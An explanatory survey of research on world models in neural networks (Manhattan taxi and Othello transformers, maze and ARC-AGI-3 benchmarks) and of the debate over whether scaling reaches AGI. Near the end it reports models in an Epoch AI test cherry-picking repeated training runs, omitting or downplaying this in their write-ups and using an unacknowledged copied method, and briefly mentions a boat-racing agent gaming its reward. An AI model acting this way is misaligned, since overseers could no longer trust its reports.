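A Blocksworld problem comes with a full description of the blocks and the legal moves, but a traveller in a strange town has to work out the layout on the way. Agents trained only to navigate can form a rough map in memory, as the blind agents did. It is harder to tell whether a network trained to predict text also forms one, because its directions can be right most of the time even if it has no consistent map.

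### The map implied by a taxi network

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, north-east, east". The networks never saw a map and only had to predict the next turn. The real street map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of road.

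A network's implicit map is the street plan implied by its predictions. The researchers counted a network as accepting a route if it gave every turn in the route a probability above 1 per cent. A network has recovered the true map if, at every point of every trip, it accepts exactly the routes that the real streets allow.

Checking single turns is a poor test of this. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. They therefore tested longer stretches of route in two ways. If two routes lead to the same corner on the way to the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different corners, and a continuation is possible from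 only one of them, the network should accept it after the route to that corner and reject it after the other route.

The taxi records contained only pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers filled in the routes using the shortest route, the shortest route after random changes to each street's length, or a random walk. In the detour tests, each turn had a fixed chance of being replaced by a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there. The table gives the results in per cent.

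| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100 | almost 100 | almost 100 |
| Same corner treated alike | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Different corners told apart | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour per turn | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8 | 3 | 100 |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0 | 0 | 74 |

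Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips failed. The training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of trips met a detour, and a single detour was evidently enough to make most of those trips fail.

The researchers also drew a map from the random-walk network's directions for 6,400 trips. Their program kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever the directions allowed. The map still contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and roads that could exist only as flyovers above other roads. When they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate, it was much closer to Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

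### A board inside the network

Two years earlier, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had reported an apparently opposite result in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained an eight-layer transformer on records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The records listed only the squares the players chose, so the network was not given the rules, the disc colours or the board.

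After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. It had not memorised the games. When the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves, left every game that began with it out of the training data, and then tested the network on games that included those openings, the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

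They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal numbers. The best probes misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe alone can't show whether the network uses this information, so the researchers altered the internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even though the list of moves it had received had not changed.

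The simplest probes in the earlier Othello study, which only took weighted sums, never got below 20 per cent error. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained that the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A weighted sum is enough to recover the board when the probe uses those labels. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with larger and newer designs, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence of a learned board.

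Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the Othello networks. The network trained on random games did well and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on about 112,000 games between championship players failed at once. In both Othello and Manhattan, networks trained on random games or routes recovered far more of the structure than networks trained on expert games or efficient routes. One likely reason is that experts and efficient drivers leave most of the possible positions and streets unvisited. The random training sets were also much larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

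### A second look at the taxi network

The random-walk network, which coped best with detours, had produced the map with impossible streets. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside that network, as others had done for Othello, and found an accurate map. For 99.6 per cent of the intersections they tested, they could correctly read the taxi's location from the network's internal numbers at least 90 per cent of the time. When they altered those numbers to place the taxi at a different intersection, the next turn usually fitted the new location. The network also had an internal signal that tracked the direction of the destination. Without this signal, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

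The network went wrong because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It represents each intersection as a direction in a space of 1,600 numbers, but packs more than 4,500 of these directions into a small part of that space. The average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48 degrees, so a signal for one also registers at about two-thirds strength for the other. The correct signal is usually the strongest, but late in a long trip, with the destination still far away, it fades and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. The network then outputs a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the actual one. Vafa and colleagues' map-drawing test produced many such trips because its destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with nine in training.

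To test their explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success in their detour test rose from 63 to 72 per cent. These gains support the explanation, but the method doesn't fix the network, because someone has to supply the correct position and more than a quarter of the detour trips still failed.

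Their defence also applies only to the random-walk network. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably read off the position at only 13 per cent of intersections. So the network that gave the best directions had the worst map, though a passenger would not notice until a road was closed. Vafa and colleagues' main warning therefore stands.

Better training and a better design both help, so none of this amounts to a ceiling. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, reran the taxi task with 48 narrow layers instead of 12 wide ones and found that depth improved the results substantially and width hardly mattered. Merrill and Sabharwal had found the same for tracking shuffled objects. In Beckmann and colleagues' detour test, a narrow 48-layer network of this kind succeeded on 77.5 per cent of trips. The network that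 succeeded on 63 per cent had about 17 times as many parameters.

### The same maze as a drawing and as a list

The taxi and Othello networks learned one fixed world from millions of examples. A general language model has to deal with a maze it meets for the first time in its input, and it does much better with some descriptions than with others. Here is a maze of nine squares, where # is a wall and a dot is an opening:

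```
#######
#A.B.C#
###.#.#
#D.E#F#
#.#.###
#G#H.I#
#######
```

The same maze as a list of links is:

A–B, B–C, B–E, C–F, D–E, D–G, E–H, H–I

The way from A to I is A, B, E, H, I. A person sees it in the drawing at a glance, but a language model receives the drawing as one long string. The opening below B comes eight characters after B, counting the line break, and E comes eight characters after that. To tell that B and E are connected, the model must work out which characters share a column, which is harder if the program that prepares its input has merged several characters into one token. In the list, the link B–E is written out, so finding a route takes only a series of look-ups, as in reachability.

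Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, tested DeepSeek-Chat, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on mazes presented as lists of links between squares or as grids of characters. There were 50 mazes of each size from 5 × 5 to 9 × 9. When told to reason step by step, Gemini solved 80 to 86 per cent of the mazes up to 7 × 7 from lists, but only 16 to 34 per cent from grids. Results also depended on the instructions. With lists of 5 × 5 mazes, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none when simply asked for the path, but 78 per cent when told to reason first.

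The researchers conclude that these models have no robust model of space, because a robust one would not depend on the format. That is reasonable for the models they tested, but most were the small, cheap versions that companies sell alongside their best ones, so the results can't show whether the strongest models depend on the format as much. The scoring was also strict. Many mazes had several possible routes, but an answer counted only if it matched the stored solution exactly.

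### Where a long route goes wrong

In *Lost in Aggregation*, Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026) tried to find out which part of navigation fails. They gave 1,050 mazes, from 3 × 3 to 30 × 30 squares, to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had to write out the whole path in one answer. DeepSeek-V3, the best of the three, solved 96 per cent of the 3 × 3 mazes, 6 per cent of the 10 × 10 mazes and none of the larger ones. The other two solved none of the 10 × 10 mazes.

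Jiang and colleagues also asked single questions about the same mazes, such as which neighbouring squares are open, whether a square is a dead end, and which way the goal lies. The models answered 30 to 75 per cent of these correctly, even for 10 × 10 mazes. The researchers conclude that the models have the separate skills but can't combine them over a long route.

The figures support only part of this. The question about open neighbours had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The models scored 34 to 38 per cent on 10 × 10 mazes. On dead ends, where guessing would score 50 per cent, average scores ranged from 50 to 64 per cent, depending on maze size. The models were clearly strong only on sense of direction, and this was mainly true of GPT-4o, which scored 76 per cent. A model that often misjudges which squares are open will fail on a long route even if it combines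 its skills perfectly.

The better evidence comes from the models' choices at junctions. In 10 × 10 mazes, they picked the right branch 48 per cent of the time when asked about one junction alone, but only 30 per cent of the time while writing out a route. In 30 × 30 mazes, the figures were 40 and 12 per cent. Separate errors that merely add up would not produce this gap. The models may have done worse on routes partly because they lost track of their position, as the taxi network did. Jumps between squares that don't touch rose from 8 per cent of moves in the smallest mazes to 38 per cent at 20 × 20, while the models ran into walls on no more than 8 per cent of moves at any size.

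GPT-4o's success rate on 10 × 10 mazes rose from 0 to 80 per cent when an ordinary program followed the corridors, backed out of dead ends and called the model only at junctions. With the same program, the rate fell to almost zero on 30 × 30 mazes.

All three models date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers also ran a small test of OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model, which coped with somewhat larger sizes but failed by 15 × 15. These collapse points probably don't apply to the best current models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro now solves long planning problems that GPT-4.1 could not. Finding the current models' collapse points would require a new test.

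Jiang and colleagues also presented their smallest mazes, up to 7 × 7, as pictures. GPT-4o solved none of the 150. It solved only 15 per cent of them from a list of open squares, its best format, so difficulty reading pictures explains only part of the failure. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 scored 5 and 17 per cent with pictures, but both are text-only models, so those scores probably reflect lucky guesses about very small mazes. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how one model from 2024 read pictures, but does not show how today's models compare with people at judging space from images or video.

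### Mazes the player cannot see

A real traveller usually starts without a complete map. In Potapov (2026), *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, the player receives only the size of the maze and a starting position. It then moves one square at a time and reads messages, such as a notice that a wall blocks the way. It must find a key, open a treasure chest and leave by the only exit. Some mazes also have rivers that carry the player in an unknown direction and pits that drop it somewhere else.

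Potapov mainly tested four light models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and MiniMax M2.7) and compared them with a program that moved at random. In the easiest 3 × 3 mazes, Gemini succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and the random program in 24 per cent. GPT-4o mini did worse than the random program in every group of mazes. In the one group of 5 × 4 mazes, which had both rivers and pits, the four models succeeded in 0 to 3 per cent of attempts, no better than the random program's 3.2 per cent.

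Potapov takes this as a sign that light models do no better than chance in mazes of 5 × 4 or larger, but he tested nothing larger, and that group of mazes differed from most of the others in its hazards as well as its size. Stronger models did much better in the same mazes. In a few runs with the full allowance of 200 steps, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 40. When the program had them write notes to themselves before each move, these figures rose to 60 and 70 per cent. Potapov considers that far below human performance but gives no human scores for these mazes.

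Everything in the notes followed from messages the models had already received. The notes helped because the models no longer had to work out their position from the whole history at every move.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general intelligence, released a set of games with no stated rules or goal. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 squares in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, such as keys and clicking on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from the web would be of little use.

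Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on the number of actions. For each level a model completes, it gets

(h/a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human benchmark, roughly the middle result among the people who finished that level. If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25 per cent for the level, and if it takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. The formula is based on SPL, the measure used for navigation agents, but the squaring punishes wasted moves more heavily. A model can score slightly more than 100 per cent on a level, though not on a whole game.

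Later levels also count for more. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it needs twice as many actions as people on those three levels, it scores 10 per cent.

Because of this formula, an ordinary person would also score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI estimated from records of human play that the average tester would get about 48 per cent, according to Agentpedia's *GPT-5.6 Sol ARC-AGI-3 Agent Harness Guide*.

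When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. ARC Prize studied 160 replays and reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the models often correctly identified an action's local effect but misunderstood how the whole game worked. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the top score by July as 7.8 per cent.

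Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then jumped. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on an adapted one. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and 100 per cent on the adapted one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

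| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reports that the model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track positions and plan moves.

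### What the adapted setup changes

The two setups differ in what a model keeps from one turn to the next. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses the conversation when it gets long. On the standard setup, a model has to work out again anything it learned about a game but left out of its notes.

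Memory made more difference than extra reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent on the standard setup with maximum reasoning. On games it solved in both setups, the adapted runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens. The adapted run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, while the standard run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000, because the model retained more information in the adapted setup and so needed fewer moves.

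OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Agentpedia, keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the conversation raised its score on the public practice games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its own products do.

That is a fair argument, since human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. But the standard setup is meant to treat every company's models alike, so Fable's 79 per cent should be compared with Astra's 70.3, not its 100. TNW makes the same point about a widely repeated comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, two scores that came from different setups. On the standard setup alone, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months is still very large.

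Zeng and colleagues' system gives models a strategy, which is different from keeping their reasoning. The models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens and use it to plan. Zeng and colleagues report scores of about 99 per cent with Claude models on the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study. Astra's results come from games that the foundation keeps private. Help of this kind may not carry over from one game to another. One such system raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

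Even though the private games are hidden, a company could prepare for them by generating thousands of games similar to ARC-AGI-3 and training a model on them. The foundation suspects that companies trained earlier models, on purpose or by accident, on large numbers of puzzles resembling its previous tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' number code for colours without having been given it. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to make such training less useful, but outsiders can't check what a company trained on.

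In the spring, the foundation argued that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, works only in fields where it already has knowledge. Astra's performance in games designed to require no such knowledge is strong evidence against that claim, unless OpenAI had in effect trained it on this kind of game beforehand.

Systems built specially for the games can run on far less hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one, based on an open model, that scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access. It did not train on the test games. Like Potapov's note-taking agents, it kept written files of confirmed rules and ideas it had ruled out.

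Even a perfect score leaves much of navigation untested. The models receive each frame as a table of colour codes, so they don't have to recognise anything in a picture. Potapov also objects that such games show the player nearly everything at once, whereas a traveller has to remember streets that are out of sight.

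## The dispute over whether scaling is enough, 2018 to 2026

The best score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup rose from 0.5 to 79 per cent in eight months, but some of the field's best-known researchers still think larger versions of today's models will never do everything a brain does. Most of these sceptics expect neural networks of some kind to do so, but think one or more new ideas are missing. They usually call the goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition but mostly means something close to brain-level performance.

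### Marcus's ten concerns

In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus set out ten concerns about deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. He wrote in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and that AGI would also require other techniques. He accepted that with unlimited data and computing power there might be little need for anything else. But data are always limited, so a network has to cope with cases unlike its examples, and Marcus thought networks did this badly. His own network, trained on even numbers, had earlier failed to copy odd ones.

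One of his examples was a network that had learned to play the Atari game Breakout very well but failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In another experiment, adding a distracting sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering models from 75 to 36 per cent. People, by contrast, can learn from a single definition. Someone told that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can work out at once whether they have one.

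The 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* lists more of his complaints. He said networks struggled with nested structure and open-ended inference, confused correlation with causation, made poor use of prior knowledge and were hard to interpret.

Deep learning did not hit the predicted wall, and some of Marcus's specific complaints have weakened. He doubted that networks could tell "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary". Current language models handle such sentences easily, and a proof of 17 million lines is full of nested structure. He was partly right about definitions. A language model can use a new word as soon as its input explains it, but only after training on trillions of other words.

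Marcus's complaint that neural networks need too much data has held up best. His complaint that they transfer poorly to new situations has partly held up, since the taxi network trained on shortest routes failed as soon as it had to make detours. His remedies have also done better than his forecast. He recommended learning without labelled examples, which is how language models learn from text, and combining networks with symbolic methods, as mathematicians do when they pair a model with a proof checker. The checker only accepts or rejects the model's reasoning, though, while Marcus wanted symbolic methods to do part of the reasoning.

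Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argued similarly against networks as a basis for AGI. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat top players after the equivalent of 200 years of human practice, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races, on maps it already knew. These limits are good evidence about a network trained on one game but weaker evidence about networks in general, because GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on almost every level of games designed to be unfamiliar.

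### LeCun's comparison with a child

Yann LeCun objects mainly to the data language models are trained on. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist and told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. He agrees that language models are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but he thinks they lack the understanding of the physical world that children get by watching it and acting in it.

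The Chinese news site DoNews gives his arithmetic in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, at about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

child: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes = 115 terabytes

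LeCun estimates that the text used to train a language model and the data a small child takes in through the eyes alone each come to about 100 terabytes. Reading that much text at 250 words a minute would take a person more than 100,000 years without a break. He concludes that training on text can never be enough for human-level AI.

The figures are plausible, but bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing. Text is repetitive too. With a loss of 1.97, Chinchilla's predictions could compress each token to about 2.8 bits, or 0.36 bytes, which would reduce all that text to between 7 and 11 terabytes. The child's data would still be larger only if the signals from the eyes compress by a factor of less than about 11 to 16.

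Ordinary video compresses far more than that. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 190 megabytes a second, and a streaming service sends it at about 0.6 megabytes a second, a reduction of roughly 300 times. At that rate the child's 115 terabytes would shrink to 0.4 terabytes, about a twentieth of the text. This overstates the saving, because the retina has already compressed the signals from more than 100 million light-sensitive cells into about a million nerve fibres. The right compression factor is uncertain, so it is also uncertain whether the child's data or the text is larger.

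A defender of LeCun can reply that repetition helps a learner. A network can predict the hidden half of a scene only because the visible half contains some of the same information, and data with no repetition would look like noise. That is a fair point, but it also means that neither the raw nor the compressed size of the data shows how much a child learns from seeing. Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes and still develop human intelligence. Their case counts against the importance of visual data, but not against the need for experience of the physical world, because they still move, touch and hear.

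LeCun's alternative is itself a neural network. According to Transformer, his design, called JEPA, turns a scene into a more compact description and predicts the description of what comes next, rather than every pixel of a video. It can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. A second system would use these predictions to simulate possible actions before choosing one. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, moved particular objects on command although it had not seen them before.

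So far such planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks. Other world models generate realistic scenes but allow little action in them. An AI agent can move around in worlds generated by Google's Genie 3 for only a few minutes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They may improve as language models did, but they would need much more video of everyday tasks, which is scarce.

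### One or two big ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who argued that the brain is a biological computer, has also become doubtful about scaling. He told an interviewer that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that now it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He still expects machines to match the brain, but no longer thinks that making the same models larger will achieve this.

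Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Transformer reports both men's views.

Such forecasts are hard to judge because nobody has defined what counts as a big idea. Reinforcement learning, for example, made DeepSeek's model far better at maths without adding any parameters. A sceptic could call that a new idea and therefore proof that scaling alone wasn't enough, while an optimist could call it more training of the same transformer by a method that had existed for decades.

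The heads of the largest AI companies have been more confident. In early 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that systems pointing to AGI were "coming into view", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AGI could come as early as 2026, according to Fortune (2025). Such predictions also help to justify their companies' spending, as Fortune points out. But there is evidence behind them. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives these results:

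| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | about 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

The length of the tasks grew 1,440-fold in about four years, doubling roughly every four or five months. If that continued, models would reach tasks that take a working month, about 160 hours, within another year and a half.

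But succeeding half the time isn't enough for most jobs. If a model's chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of work, one that completes 12-hour tasks half the time can complete only 10-minute tasks with 99 per cent reliability. Real models can notice and fix some mistakes, so the gap may be smaller. The trend is strong evidence that present methods can still produce improvements, but it doesn't show how large those improvements will be.

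Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives a structural reason to doubt that scaling is enough in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He says current methods all train "large feedforward circuits", which must be enormous to represent some concepts even roughly and still leave gaps. Ordinary players can therefore beat supposedly superhuman Go programs by steering them into positions they evaluate incorrectly.

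Russell's description fits a single forward pass, which is a circuit of fixed depth. A model that writes a chain of thought runs that circuit repeatedly and, with enough steps, can in principle carry out any computation. His Go example still shows that training can leave gaps even in a task a network performs extremely well. Russell also called the gains since GPT-4 "incremental and expensive". The article treated the absence of GPT-5 as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released the model later that year.

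### What the AAAI survey found

The figure that sceptics quote most often comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025 with a report by 24 experienced researchers.

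The survey had 475 respondents. Just over half were in North America, and about 20 per cent were students. Sixty-seven per cent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research, so people who train the largest models were probably a small minority.

The respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body, and 36 per cent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the share who answered the questions on AGI was in the same range, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to answer.

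The survey's phrase "current AI approaches" could include reinforcement learning or networks trained on video, although Live Science reported the result as a verdict on large language models. The phrase also leaves open whether the reasoning models that had just appeared counted as scaling or as something new. And the question was about only one route to AGI, so someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI soon by another route. In the survey's section on embodied AI, the panel even wrote that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level robots.

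Of the respondents who answered on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. But there is no agreed way to measure that share. For example, a language model that writes a program, runs it and checks the result uses symbolic tools throughout, but a trained network decides what to do with them.

Other surveys do little to update AAAI's result. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is newer than AAAI's paper, but the 4,260 AI researchers it surveyed answered in June and July 2024. In a 2023 survey of almost 3,000 researchers, the combined forecast gave AI a 50 per cent chance of doing every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. That forecast is compatible with AAAI's result if researchers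 expect new ideas to arrive by then. O'Donovan and colleagues distrust such forecasts altogether, because asking scientists for predictions hides how uncertain and divided they are.

Events since then have weakened some of the reasons for doubt. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings the AAAI panel identified, including poor long-term planning, no continuous learning and no human-like memory of past events. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more planning problems than a prize-winning planning program. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two versions of Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially with practice on a test in which models play the same board game ten times. One game is a narrow test of lifelong learning, but the result shows that some models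 can learn from experience after training.

### Whether money can buy the missing ideas

Investors have begun to pay for alternatives. Transformer gives these figures:

| Company | Founder | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Reinforcement learning without human data | over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
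| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with symbolic methods | $13.5 million |

The total is about $3.3 billion, roughly the cost of seven training runs like Grok 4's and less than half a per cent of what four large technology companies planned to spend in 2026. It understates spending on new ideas, because the large companies are looking for them too. Google DeepMind is developing its own world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new designs.

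Silver led the work on AlphaZero, which beat the chess program Stockfish without studying any human games. A system that learns from its own experience doesn't depend on the supply of human text, and it might discover things that no person has written down. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, while rewards for other tasks are easy to get wrong. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled to collect them instead of finishing the race.

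Cao thinks that language models can only recombine what they have stored. He compares them to a net that has holes however densely it is woven. His company's example is a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporter and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same task and thought the result looked similar. Scientists had also published on such structures for decades, so the example doesn't show that a new kind of system was necessary. In October 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced new mathematical results, mostly from single prompts, which is evidence against Cao's general claim.

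Money can pay more people to try more ideas and buy the chips to test them at a realistic size, but it can't guarantee when they will succeed. It also helps much less if researchers can't tell which ideas work. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Ren (2026) studied seven methods by which AI agents try to improve their own instructions, skills and stored notes, using six models and more than 10 million model calls. The agents proposed useful changes, but the tests were so noisy that the selection step was no better than chance at separating helpful changes from harmful ones.

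Suppose two versions of an agent each succeed on about half of 500 test tasks. Chance alone typically produces a difference of about 3 percentage points between them, so a real improvement of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. For a 2-point improvement to be twice the typical chance difference, each version needs about 5,000 tasks. A program can mark 5,000 maths answers cheaply, but paying experts to judge 5,000 research plans would be very expensive, and they would often disagree.

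### AI's part in AI research

The largest companies hope that AI will help find the missing ideas. If better models speed up research and that research produces still better models, progress could accelerate, a process called recursive self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* notes that AI now writes code, runs experiments and sometimes tests ideas of its own, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

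*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers chose a training method that humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen that method, 3,000 chip-hours each to develop a new method of their own. This computing cost $6,000 per model, at $2 an hour. The models had no internet access and had to do everything, from thinking of ideas to analysing the results.

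Neither method came close to the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After allowing for the slowdown and for changes outside the task's rules, the figure was 15 per cent, and Sol seems to have reached that figure by copying older methods. Fable's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. This inflates the result, as both models stated in their own reasoning. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about one and a half standard deviations above the typical one. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable's mentioned them only briefly. A person would have to check all such work, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

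Newer models were probably trained on descriptions of the method, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a partial copy of the method that it did not acknowledge. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method but abandoned it after several failed experiments. These results suggest that carrying out a research idea, and not only having one, is still difficult for models.

An important weakness of the test is that it compares two models with a single human success. Nobody knows how many researchers would have found something as good with the same budget, so the 15 per cent figure does not compare AI with a typical researcher. But a second study supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents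 did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

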